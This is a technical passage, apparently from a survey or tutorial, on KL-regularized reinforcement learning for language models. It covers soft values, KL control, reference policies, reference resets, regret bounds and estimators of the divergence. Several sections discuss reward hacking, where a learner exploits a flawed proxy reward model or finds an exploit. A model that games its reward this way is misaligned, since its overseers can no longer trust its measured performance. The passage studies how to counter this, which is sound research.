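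The cancellation also determines which tokens count towards the penalty. When an agent searches the web, its transcript contains tokens the model wrote and tokens the search engine returned. The search results are part of the environment, so they should add nothing to the penalty. Adding the difference between their log-probabilities under the two policies would penalize the learner for text that neither policy produced.

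### Soft values

When the penalty is part of the return, the value of a state has to include later penalties. Schulman and colleagues define the value of a policy as the expected discounted sum of r_t − β KL_t, where KL_t is the divergence at step t. Their action value, Q, is the expected value of the same sum after taking a particular action, but without the current step's penalty, which doesn't depend on the action the policy draws.

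The best policy follows by working backwards. The last step is a single choice, whose best score is β log Σ π_ref exp(r/β). At the step before, an action earns its own reward plus the best score available afterwards. This is a single choice again, with Q in place of r. Repeating the argument gives, for every state,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β ),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

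V is the soft value, the best achievable total of reward minus penalties from a state onwards. The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. As β goes to zero, the logarithm term becomes the largest Q, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

### Planning around later penalties

Suppose β is 1 and the learner makes two choices in a row, with no discounting. The reference policy first picks L or R with equal probability. After L, one action earns a reward of 2 and has a reference probability of 0.5. After R, one action earns a reward of 4 but has a reference probability of 0.01. All other actions earn nothing.

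The soft value after L is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43, and after R it is log(0.01e⁴ + 0.99) = 0.43. The optimal policy therefore picks L with probability e^1.43/(e^1.43 + e^0.43) = 0.73. The reward after R is twice as large, but always taking the rewarded action there would incur a KL penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which exceeds the reward of 4. After R, the optimal policy takes the rewarded action only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent after L.

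If the second step has no penalty, the learner can count on 2 after L and 4 after R, and picks R with probability 0.88. Under the full objective, this policy has an expected reward of 3.76 and a divergence of 4.47 nats, so it scores −0.71. The optimum scores 1.05, and staying at the reference policy scores 0.52. A penalty inside the return prevents this mistake because the learner takes later penalties into account when it makes the first choice. (A gradient that ignores them is wrong for the same reason.)

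The next table lists the four possible trajectories under the optimal policy.

| Trajectory | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratios | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, rewarded | 2 | 0.250 | 0.645 | 0.381, 0.566 | 1.053 |
| L, unrewarded | 0 | 0.250 | 0.087 | 0.381, −1.434 | 1.053 |
| R, rewarded | 4 | 0.005 | 0.095 | −0.624, 3.571 | 1.053 |
| R, unrewarded | 0 | 0.495 | 0.173 | −0.624, −0.429 | 1.053 |

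Every trajectory has the same penalised return, just as every response has the same penalised reward in a single choice. We get the same fourth column if we treat each trajectory as one choice and multiply its reference probability by exp(reward).

The log-ratios also show which actions improved the learner's prospects. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

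Q − V is the advantage of an action. The right-hand side is the original reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the soft value as the potential. In the first row, choosing L has zero reward, but its log-ratio is 0.381 because it raises the soft value from 1.053 to 1.434.

Because Q, V and π determine one another, a learner can fit Q to observed returns instead of adjusting π directly. Schulman and colleagues relate the two approaches by substituting V + β log(π/π_ref) for Q in the squared-error loss and drawing the samples from the current policy. A gradient descent step on this loss is then β times the penalised policy gradient, plus a step that improves the estimate of V.

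The formula for a policy's shortfall in a single choice also holds for a sequence of actions. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, writes the difference between the optimal score and a policy's score as β times the KL divergence from the policy's trajectories to those of π*. For the policy that ignored the second penalty, that divergence is 1.76 nats, which equals the difference between the optimal score of 1.05 and the policy's score of −0.71.

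### KL control

In KL control, the reference is the distribution p over next states that a physical system follows without control, called the passive dynamics. In the problems that Todorov introduced in 2006, the controller directly chooses a probability distribution u over the next state. At each step it incurs a cost q(x) for being in state x, plus KL(u‖p) for deviating from the passive dynamics.

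Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out that without the second cost the controller could jump straight to the state with the lowest cost. With it, any move that is impossible under the passive dynamics has infinite cost. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, give the example of a prosthetic device controlled by brain signals. Its passive dynamics might be the movements that use the least energy, so the KL cost discourages movements that use much more.

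Let v(x) be the lowest achievable total cost from state x. Minimising over u gives

v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)).

This is the soft Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards and β equal to 1. It is not linear in v, but it becomes linear after the substitution z = exp(−v):

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

For example, take a corridor with two cells, A and B, and an exit beyond B. Left alone, a particle in B moves to A or to the exit with equal probability, and a particle in A stays there or moves to B with equal probability. Each step costs 0.223, so exp(−q) is 0.8, and z is 1 at the exit. The equations are

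z_A = 0.4 z_A + 0.4 z_B and z_B = 0.4 z_A + 0.4,

and their solution is z_A = 4/11 and z_B = 6/11. The lowest total costs are therefore 1.01 from A and 0.61 from B, compared with 1.34 and 0.89 if the controller does nothing. The best controller multiplies each passive probability by the z of the destination and rescales. From B, it sends the particle to the exit 73 per cent of the time, and from A, it moves the particle to B 60 per cent of the time.

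Applying the linear equation repeatedly shows that z(x) is the average of exp(−total cost) over uncontrolled runs from x. One can therefore estimate z(x) by running the uncontrolled system many times from x and recording the costs, although rare runs with low total cost may dominate the average. Kappen independently found the version for continuous time and space, known as path integral control, in 2005. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, list applications including robot navigation, aggressive car manoeuvres and flying teams of quadrotors. They also note that one can combine solutions to several such problems to solve new ones.

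The language-model version replaces the passive dynamics with π_ref, and z with exp(V/β). In the two-step example, exp(V) is 4.19 after L and 1.54 after R. At the start, it is the average of the two, 2.87. Sequence Tutor, an early system, applied KL control to networks that generate sequences such as melodies.

The equation is linear only if choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state. If an action has a random outcome, Q contains the average of V over the outcomes, and the exponential of that average is not the average of the exponentials. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses KL control as a model of how brains plan, therefore starts with mazes where each action leads to exactly one place and treats random transitions separately.

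### When the environment is random

Random outcomes also limit the Bayesian reading of π*. If we multiply each reference trajectory's probability by exp(R/β), where R is its total reward, and rescale, we get a new distribution over trajectories. By the single-choice argument, this distribution maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence among all distributions over trajectories. But a learner can't produce every such distribution, because it controls only its actions and not how the environment responds.

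Suppose a learner chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1 per cent. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β is 1. The ticket's expected reward is 0.1, so under the soft Bellman equation the learner picks it with probability e^0.1/(e^0.1 + e) = 0.29. In the reweighted distribution, the ticket appears in 98.8 per cent of trajectories and 99.6 per cent of the tickets win, because the reweighting changes the lottery's odds as well as the policy.

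A learner that bought tickets at that rate would still win only 1 per cent of the time. It would earn 0.11 on average, compared with 0.74 for the soft-optimal policy and 0.55 for the reference. As *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains, conditioning on success favours trajectories in which chance events went the right way, even if the agent could not control those events.

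The same error appears in the equation for Q. Levine shows that exact inference replaces the average over next states with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[ exp(V(s′)/β) ].

An unlikely but very good outcome can dominate this expression, so the resulting policy seeks risk. In the lottery, the ticket's value becomes 5.40 instead of 0.1. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

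Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy, which recovers the soft Bellman equation. The optimal policy is then the one that minimises the KL divergence from its trajectory distribution to the posterior. In the lottery example, the highest J any policy can achieve is 0.65, while the reweighted distribution scores β log Z = 4.72.

The problem does not arise in plain text generation if the reward is deterministic. The next state is always the old text with the chosen token added, so every distribution over finished texts is the distribution of some policy. If a grader gives the same text different scores on different occasions, multiplying by exp(score/β) favours texts with erratic scores, for the same reason that it favours the lottery ticket.

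Agents that use tools face random environments. Search results change, other people reply unpredictably, and a program may pass a test on one run and fail on the next. If a developer keeps an agent's attempts with probability proportional to exp(R/β) and trains a model to imitate them, the model learns to take risks that succeeded by luck. In the lottery example, 98.8 per cent of the kept attempts would include buying a ticket. Reinforcement learning with the penalty in the return doesn't have this bias, because it averages each action's return over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

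Liu adds a statistical reason to avoid the exact posterior. In a "jackpot" problem, one action may lead, with a small unknown probability, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The other action always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1/4 per step. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. A jackpot with probability exp(−h/(2β)) is enough to reverse the exact posterior's preference. Detecting it takes on the order of exp(h/(2β)) samples, or about 22,000 when h/β is 20. The soft-optimal policy barely depends on such a rare event. In simulations, the error in its estimated action probability was below 0.1 after eight samples of each action in each state.

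Dvijotham and Todorov let the designer make the controller cautious, neutral or risk-seeking by replacing the KL cost with a Rényi divergence. This family of divergences includes KL as a limiting case, and the equation remains linear after a similar substitution. The cautious version is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks the actual transitions and incurs a KL cost for departing from the controller's choice. This adversary changes the transitions, whereas the one in the worst-case reading of the penalty changes the reward.

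### What discounting changes

A discount factor γ reduces later rewards and later penalties by the same proportion. Within each step, β still sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, but later rewards and penalties have less effect on the first choice. In the two-step example, setting γ to 0.5 lowers the probability of L from 0.73 to 0.62 and leaves the choices after L and R unchanged.

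Levine shows that discounting is equivalent to ending each run with probability 1 − γ after every step. Liu's formula for the shortfall therefore still holds with discounting if its trajectories can end early in this way. These random endings, which the learner can't control, make even a deterministic environment random, so reweighting whole trajectories by their discounted reward no longer gives the optimal policy. In the example, it would give the rewarded action after L a probability of 73 per cent instead of the optimal 88 per cent. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which avoids this discrepancy.

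For tasks that never end, the learner can maximise the average score per step instead. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) show that the soft Bellman equation keeps its form, with the best average score subtracted from each reward. They distinguish this KL penalty from one on the joint distribution of states and actions, which also penalises the learner for visiting different states from the reference policy.

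### How fast a penalised learner can learn

Theorists measure how well an algorithm learns by its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. Worst-case regret grows like √T without a penalty, but can grow like log T with a KL penalty if the shortfall is measured on the penalised objective.

A KL penalty makes small errors in estimated rewards matter less. Suppose two actions have equal rewards, β is 1, the reference policy is even, and the learner overestimates one reward by 0.1. It picks that action 52.5 per cent of the time, and its shortfall in the penalised objective is only 0.00125. Halving the error divides the shortfall by four. After n samples, estimation errors are typically proportional to 1/√n, so the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, and the total over T rounds grows like log T. Without the penalty, a learner may pick the wrong action outright and lose an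 amount proportional to the error, so its total shortfall can grow like the sum of 1/√n, which is proportional to √T.

Some of this appeared earlier in KL control. For Todorov's problems with known passive dynamics and state costs that change arbitrarily, Guan and colleagues proved that regret over T rounds grows at most slightly faster than T^(3/4). Neu and Gómez reduced this bound to log² T by using, in each round, the policy that would have been best for the average of the past costs.

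In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved the first log T regret bounds for learners that must discover rewards by acting, both for single choices and for sequences. Their algorithm adds a bonus to its estimates where data are scarce, then uses the reweighted policy for those estimates. The bound for sequences has an extra factor that grows with the square of the number of steps.

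For a single choice among K actions, repeated over T rounds, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that the penalty's advantage depends on β. If β is above about √(K/T), regret is at most on the order of (K/β) log² T, and no algorithm can do better than (K/β) log T in the worst case. Below that threshold, regret grows like √(KT), as it does without a penalty. With 10 actions and a million rounds, the threshold is about 0.003.

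Liu finds that, over many steps, learning a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of Kh³/(ε max(ε, β)) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of state-action pairs. This holds when ε is not too large, and no algorithm can do better in that range. The best earlier guarantee for small ε was proportional to h⁵. The factor h³ comes from random transitions that a trajectory repeats, because an error in estimating such a transition counts again at every visit. When no random transition can repeat, the leading term for small ε grows only like h².

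Liu's setting is almost the reverse of language-model training. The rewards are known, and the learner has to learn how the environment behaves, but it can sample any action in any state. In language-model training, each action is known to add a token to the text, but the model has to learn which texts earn a reward and may almost never produce them. Foster and colleagues' lower bound is more relevant to language models because it depends on how rarely the reference policy produces good responses.

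Learning from a fixed dataset can also take fewer samples than usual. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves that the number needed grows like 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε², if the data cover the states and actions that the penalised optimum uses. For the paper's simplest algorithm, the bound also contains a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of steps. With ten steps and β = 1, this factor is e¹¹⁰, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. Lowering the value estimates where data are scarce removes the exponential factor and leaves a bound proportional to H⁷.

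These fast rates all apply to J and don't carry over to the raw reward. To get within ε of the highest raw reward, a learner with a uniform reference policy over A actions needs β to be roughly ε/(h log A), and Liu's formula then gives 1/ε² again. The reference policy itself is within h³/(8β) of the penalised optimum, so if β is large enough, the learner needs no data. Part of the speed therefore comes from an easier target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why language models improve after only tens of thousands of samples, but starting from a capable model could also explain this.

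## What the choice of reference policy does

The optimal policy π* is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so a different reference gives a different optimal policy even if the reward and β stay the same. The next table compares four references in the three-response example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1.

| Reference | π_ref | π* |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) |
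| Trained model | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) |
| Dataset without the third response | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | (0.269, 0.731, 0) |
| Learner's previous version | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |

### What counts as a deviation

With a uniform reference, the learner is penalized for any departure from choosing uniformly at random, so the penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant. The learner in the first row gives the best response most often because only reward distinguishes the three responses. A uniform reference works when all three are sensible, but nearly all possible texts are gibberish. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, add that a non-uniform reference directs exploration, encouraging it in situations where the reference's actions vary and discouraging it where the reference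 nearly always takes the same action.

For language models, the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if this model has already learned from example answers, it encodes fluency, instruction-following and some information about which responses are reasonable. A model that has only learned to predict text encodes much less instruction-following. If it is the reference, answering a question instead of continuing with more questions may be a deviation from it.

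In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try actions for itself. The natural reference is the policy that produced the data, and deviating from it means choosing actions for which the data contain little evidence. In the third row of the table, the learner never gives the best response because the data never include it. This restriction is reasonable because the learner would have to guess that response's reward.

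A reference can also be a default behaviour that several tasks share. Suppose an agent has two tasks in the same building. It turns left at the first corridor 90 per cent of the time in one task and 10 per cent in the other, and it opens the door 95 per cent of the time in both. The default policy can't see which task is active. Write π_i for the policy in task i, m for the average of these policies and π₀ for the default. Then

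average KL(π_i‖π₀) = average KL(π_i‖m) + KL(m‖π₀).

The last term is zero only if π₀ = m, so the default with the lowest average penalty is the average policy. It turns left half the time and opens the door 95 per cent of the time. With this default, the agent's usual way of handling the door has no penalty in either task, but its choice of corridor has a penalty of 0.368 nats, which is how much that choice reveals about the task. If the default could depend on the task, the best one would match the agent's policy in each task, and the penalty would be zero.

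*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, considers ready-made reference policies that come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows. It assumes that the reference policy gives every available action at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the penalty for a single action can't exceed β log 100, or about 4.6β.

### References fitted to demonstrations

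Designers often have a record of an expert's actions but not the expert's policy, so they fit a model to the record and use that model as the reference. Rudner and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong when the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

The usual model is a neural network that outputs a mean action μ₀ and a variance σ₀² for each state. If the learner's policy has mean μ and variance σ², the penalty in that state is β times

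KL = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

The reference's variance is in the denominator of the KL penalty, so a reference with very small variance produces a large penalty even for a moderate disagreement. In the next table, the learner's variance is 0.01 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.5. The last column gives the slope of the reference's log-probability at the learner's mean action, and this slope enters the policy's gradient directly.

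| Reference variance | KL (nats) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 128.3 | 500 |

Low variance is appropriate near the demonstrations, where the reference policy was trained to match the expert. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't constrain the variance in states the expert didn't visit, and in Rudner and colleagues' experiments the variance collapsed towards zero away from the data. The penalty then forces the learner to copy the reference policy's arbitrary actions in unfamiliar states.

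To isolate the effect of the variance, they fixed a reference policy's mean actions at a level that achieved 60 per cent of the best performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the learner's returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

To remedy this, they fit the reference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The learner then stays close to the expert near the demonstrations and has more freedom elsewhere. Given 25 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, the method reached a stable 90 per cent success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, a leading earlier method, needed four times as many interactions.

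Another experiment gave every reference the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on their own, and changed only the method of estimating variance. With the Gaussian process, the learner reached nearly 100 per cent. With neural-network methods, including ensembles, it never passed 20 per cent. This is strong evidence that the variance causes the failure. Those networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum isn't enough. The variance has to rise in unfamiliar states, or the penalty will still pull the learner towards poor actions there.

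The remedy takes more computation. With 15,000 data points, one pass of training on a simulated running task took 46.5 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a neural-network reference. Using a single demonstration of 1,000 steps instead of all 15 demonstrations reduced the time to 16 seconds and worked just as well.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference affects which policy the learner converges to, whereas a reference that follows the learner mainly limits the size of each step. Trust-region methods limit the step size because estimates made from the current policy's samples are reliable only near that policy. Mirror descent is a general optimisation method that takes a series of such steps, penalising each one for moving away from the latest solution.

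The two kinds of penalty can work together. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse learners that have both. For a single choice with KL penalties, let c be the strength of the penalty towards the previous policy π_k. The next policy maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − c KL(π‖π_k),

and its solution, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, is

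log π_{k+1} = ( β log π* + c log π_k ) / (β + c).

Each update therefore multiplies the remaining gap to π*, measured in log-probabilities, by c/(β + c). A larger c slows convergence but doesn't change the limit. Zhan and colleagues prove a similar result over many steps and for many other penalties. With exact updates, the learner converges to the penalised optimum at every step size.

In the three-response example with β = 1 and c = 10, fifty updates close 99 per cent of the gap to (0.400, 0.389, 0.211). If we remove the fixed penalty and keep the moving one, the policy gives the third response 97 per cent of the time after fifty updates, and further updates bring this closer to 100 per cent.

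A moving reference has an effect only if the learner takes several gradient steps between updates of the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the approximation that, for nearby policies, the gradient of the KL divergence is proportional to the difference between their parameters. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes that difference zero, so the penalty has no gradient at that point. A plain policy-gradient learner that reset its reference after every step would therefore train exactly as if it had no penalty.

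That paper's own reference is an exponential moving average of the learner's parameters, which avoids sudden resets. After each step, the new average is η times the old average plus 1 − η times the learner's current parameters. With η at 0.99, the reference is about 100 steps behind a learner that moves steadily. If the learner settles, the reference catches up and the penalty fades, so it doesn't limit the total distance the learner can move either.

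### Why *k* resets amount to dividing *β* by *k*

Suppose the learner fully optimises the penalised objective, makes the result its new reference, and repeats. Each round multiplies the latest reference by exp(r/β), so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β) = π_ref exp( r/(β/k) ).

The policy after k rounds is the optimum for the original reference with penalty strength β/k. With β at 10, the example policy after five rounds is (0.561, 0.330, 0.109), the optimum for β = 2. After ten rounds it is (0.400, 0.389, 0.211), the optimum for β = 1, and after twenty it is (0.133, 0.350, 0.517), the optimum for β = 0.5.

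The result also holds for sequences of actions, even in a random environment. The soft values of later states change from round to round because the penalties that follow change with the reference. But if we average the soft values over the k rounds, the logarithms of the intermediate policies cancel, and the averages satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the original reference with penalty coefficient β/k.

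Over the ten rounds at β = 10, the penalized divergences from each round's reference add up to only 0.023 nats, while the final policy's divergence from the original policy is 0.252 nats. For small steps, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step. Someone who monitors only the divergence from the latest reference could easily miss how far the policy has moved.

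### Resets in long training runs

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* updates its reference periodically so that the model can move well away from its starting point while still under a KL constraint. ProRL, a 2025 method by Mingjie Liu and colleagues for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the learner and clears the optimiser's state (its running averages of past gradients). It replaces the reference because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

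*Scaling Up RL*, a technical report from NVIDIA (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), used the same technique in a series of eight runs. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and, later, instruction-following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores rose again. Over the whole series, average accuracy rose by 14.7 per cent on mathematics and 13.9 per cent on coding.

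This shows that training can keep making progress after a reset, but not that the new reference was responsible. Clearing the optimiser's state could also have restored progress, and later runs changed the data, the rewards and the number of responses per prompt. The penalty strength was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats would lower the objective by 0.01. The divergence or its estimate would have to become extremely large for the penalty to dominate.

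### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If the only problem were that the penalty had grown too large, lowering its coefficient β should work as well as resetting the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and its labels on pairs of summaries were used to train a smaller proxy reward model. The summarisation model was trained only on the proxy's scores, and the larger reward model was used to evaluate the final summaries.

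They trained four models with GRPO, both with a fixed reference and with one reset every 200 steps, and tuned β separately for each method. For the smallest Pythia model, they tried β from 0.03 to 0.08 with the fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
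|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The most direct comparison was between a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06 and a run with resets and β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps, their proxy scores were similar, roughly as the β/k result predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. Six rounds at 0.3 correspond to a fixed β of 0.05 rather than 0.06, but none of the fixed values tested matched the resets. Another experiment kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, which gives every round the same ideal solution as resetting would. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

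Because the ideal solutions are the same, the advantage must come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatter optima, where small changes in the model's parameters barely change its score. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradients spiked at the start of each round and then shrank after the reward levelled off. The proxy's errors on the model's current summaries shrank along with the gradients, so the next round started with a more accurate proxy. However, their proof that flatness improves accuracy assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so for language models the explanation rests on this correlation.

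Resetting the reference also does not always beat keeping it fixed. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 per cent of comparisons for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while a fixed reference won 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 per cent. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, did better than both. Two of these models trained for at most 500 steps, which allows only two resets at the interval used for summaries. Resets made little difference to DPO, changing its win rate on summaries by less than two percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

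### Coverage

The reference policy also affects how easily the learner can find good responses. Foster and colleagues measure this by the coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*/π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Z is at least 1, so the coefficient can't exceed exp(R_max/β). A strong penalty therefore makes the target easier to find by keeping it close to the reference.

Their lower bound on the number of samples comes from a problem with one hidden good response, which the reference and almost every other policy the learner could try rarely produce. The learner can search through an enormous number of parameter settings until one happens to make the response likely, or it can keep sampling from the reference until the response appears. Both take a long time if the reference almost never produces it.

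Working step by step can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps and the reference gets each one right half the time. Complete answers are correct about once in 1,024 attempts, but a learner that could check and retry each step would need only about 20 single-step attempts. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that can restart from partial responses can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, under stronger assumptions about what the model can represent.

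Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee good coverage throughout training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce a best response. They construct a problem in which the original model needs at most six attempts on average, yet policy-gradient training makes the best response extremely rare before its probability recovers. The expected reward rises the whole time. The number of training steps needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε, even with exact gradients and any strength of KL penalty towards the original model.

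A small example shows how this can start. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, an adequate one 80 per cent and the best one 10 per cent, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. If each answer has an adjustable score, the first gradient step changes the three scores in proportion to −0.082, 0.064 and 0.018. The adequate answer's score increases the most because the model gives that answer most often. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the best answer's probability falls, even though its reward is the highest.

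The penalised optimum π* never has this problem, because it gives a best response at least as often as the reference does, but it is hard to reach by gradient steps. With a fixed reference, β must be very small for the optimum to be close to the best reward, so the penalty barely restrains the learner until coverage has collapsed. With resets, each round can have a strong penalty that keeps the learner close to that round's optimum, and the policy can still move far over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that one version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as C/ε³, where C is the original model's coverage measure. The proof assumes that only the weights on a fixed set of features change, which is much simpler than training a whole language model.

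The same analysis has been applied to the Kimi models. Their training has no explicit KL penalty, but fits β log(π/π_k) to each response's reward minus the average reward, where π_k is the learner's previous version. The exact condition for π* would subtract β log Z instead of the average. In the three-response example, with the original model as π_k, the average reward is 0.350, while β log Z is 0.559 at β = 1 and 0.367 at β = 10. The approximation is therefore better when the penalty is strong, and resetting the reference keeps a strong penalty from holding the learner back permanently.

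However, resets don't help the learner find a response it never samples. If the original model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, the learner still needs about a million samples to see one. Accordingly, Huang and colleagues' bound still grows with C.

### What the learner inherits

Equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference at every β, so by the β/k result they also keep it after any number of resets. If the reference favours one of two equally rewarded writing styles by nine to one, ideal training preserves that preference however much the policy changes in other ways. The same is true of harmful habits that don't affect the reward, including unsafe behaviour that the reference learned by imitating people.

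If the reward is lower for a faulty response than for a better one, the odds of the faulty response against the better one are multiplied by exp(−d/β) each round, where d is the difference in reward. A strong penalty makes this decline slow. In the three-response example at β = 10, the first response has the lowest reward but remains the most common for the first ten rounds.

Sometimes the inherited habit is harmless in general but conflicts with the new task. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains models to reason in a new language by gradually raising the share of that language in their reasoning. Late in training, a KL penalty towards the original reference would discourage the behaviour the designers want, so they reset the reference. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together lowered performance substantially, but that experiment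 doesn't show how much the reset contributed.

Resets can also build new faults into the reference. In the third run of *Scaling Up RL*, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, so the team penalised responses that didn't end properly. A reset alone would have made the repetitive model the new reference, and the KL penalty would then have discouraged a return to normal text.

The worst-case guarantee weakens in the same way, because it allows for large overestimates only in the rewards of actions that the reference rarely takes. Suppose the learner discovers an exploit that the original reference produced once in a thousand responses, and uses it half the time by the next reset. The reset then lowers the largest overestimate that the objective can allow for in the exploit's reward from 6.9β to 0.69β.

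## Coding the penalty in the reward or in the loss

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 1,000 tokens, so no program can compute the KL divergence between two language models by summing over responses. Training programs instead estimate it from the responses that the policy generates. They either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and differentiate it. Some combinations of estimate and placement look reasonable but provide no penalty.

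### Three estimates of the divergence

Most programs use one of three formulas that go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. Write ℓ for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of a sampled response. Then

k1 = ℓ,  k2 = ½ℓ²,  k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ℓ.

The average of k1 under π is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. k2 uses the squared log-ratio, so it is never negative. Its average differs from the KL divergence but is close to it when the two policies are similar.

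The third formula adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This extra term averages to zero under π, so k3 has the same average as k1. The term tends to be negative when ℓ is positive and positive when ℓ is negative, so it cancels much of the noise. k3 is also never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1.

The next table gives the three estimates in the three-response example, where π is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), π_ref is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the true divergence is 0.164 nats.

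| Estimate | First response | Second response | Third response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.336 | 0.182 | 1.386 | 0.164 | 0.651 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.961 | 0.225 | 0.368 |
| k3 | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.636 | 0.164 | 0.237 |

The estimators k2 and k3 reduce noise the most when the policies are close. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is 20 times the divergence, while those of k2 and k3 are 1.4 times the divergence. With means 1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats, and the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 are 2, 1.7 and 1.7 times the divergence. At that distance, k2 also overestimates the divergence by 25 per cent on average.

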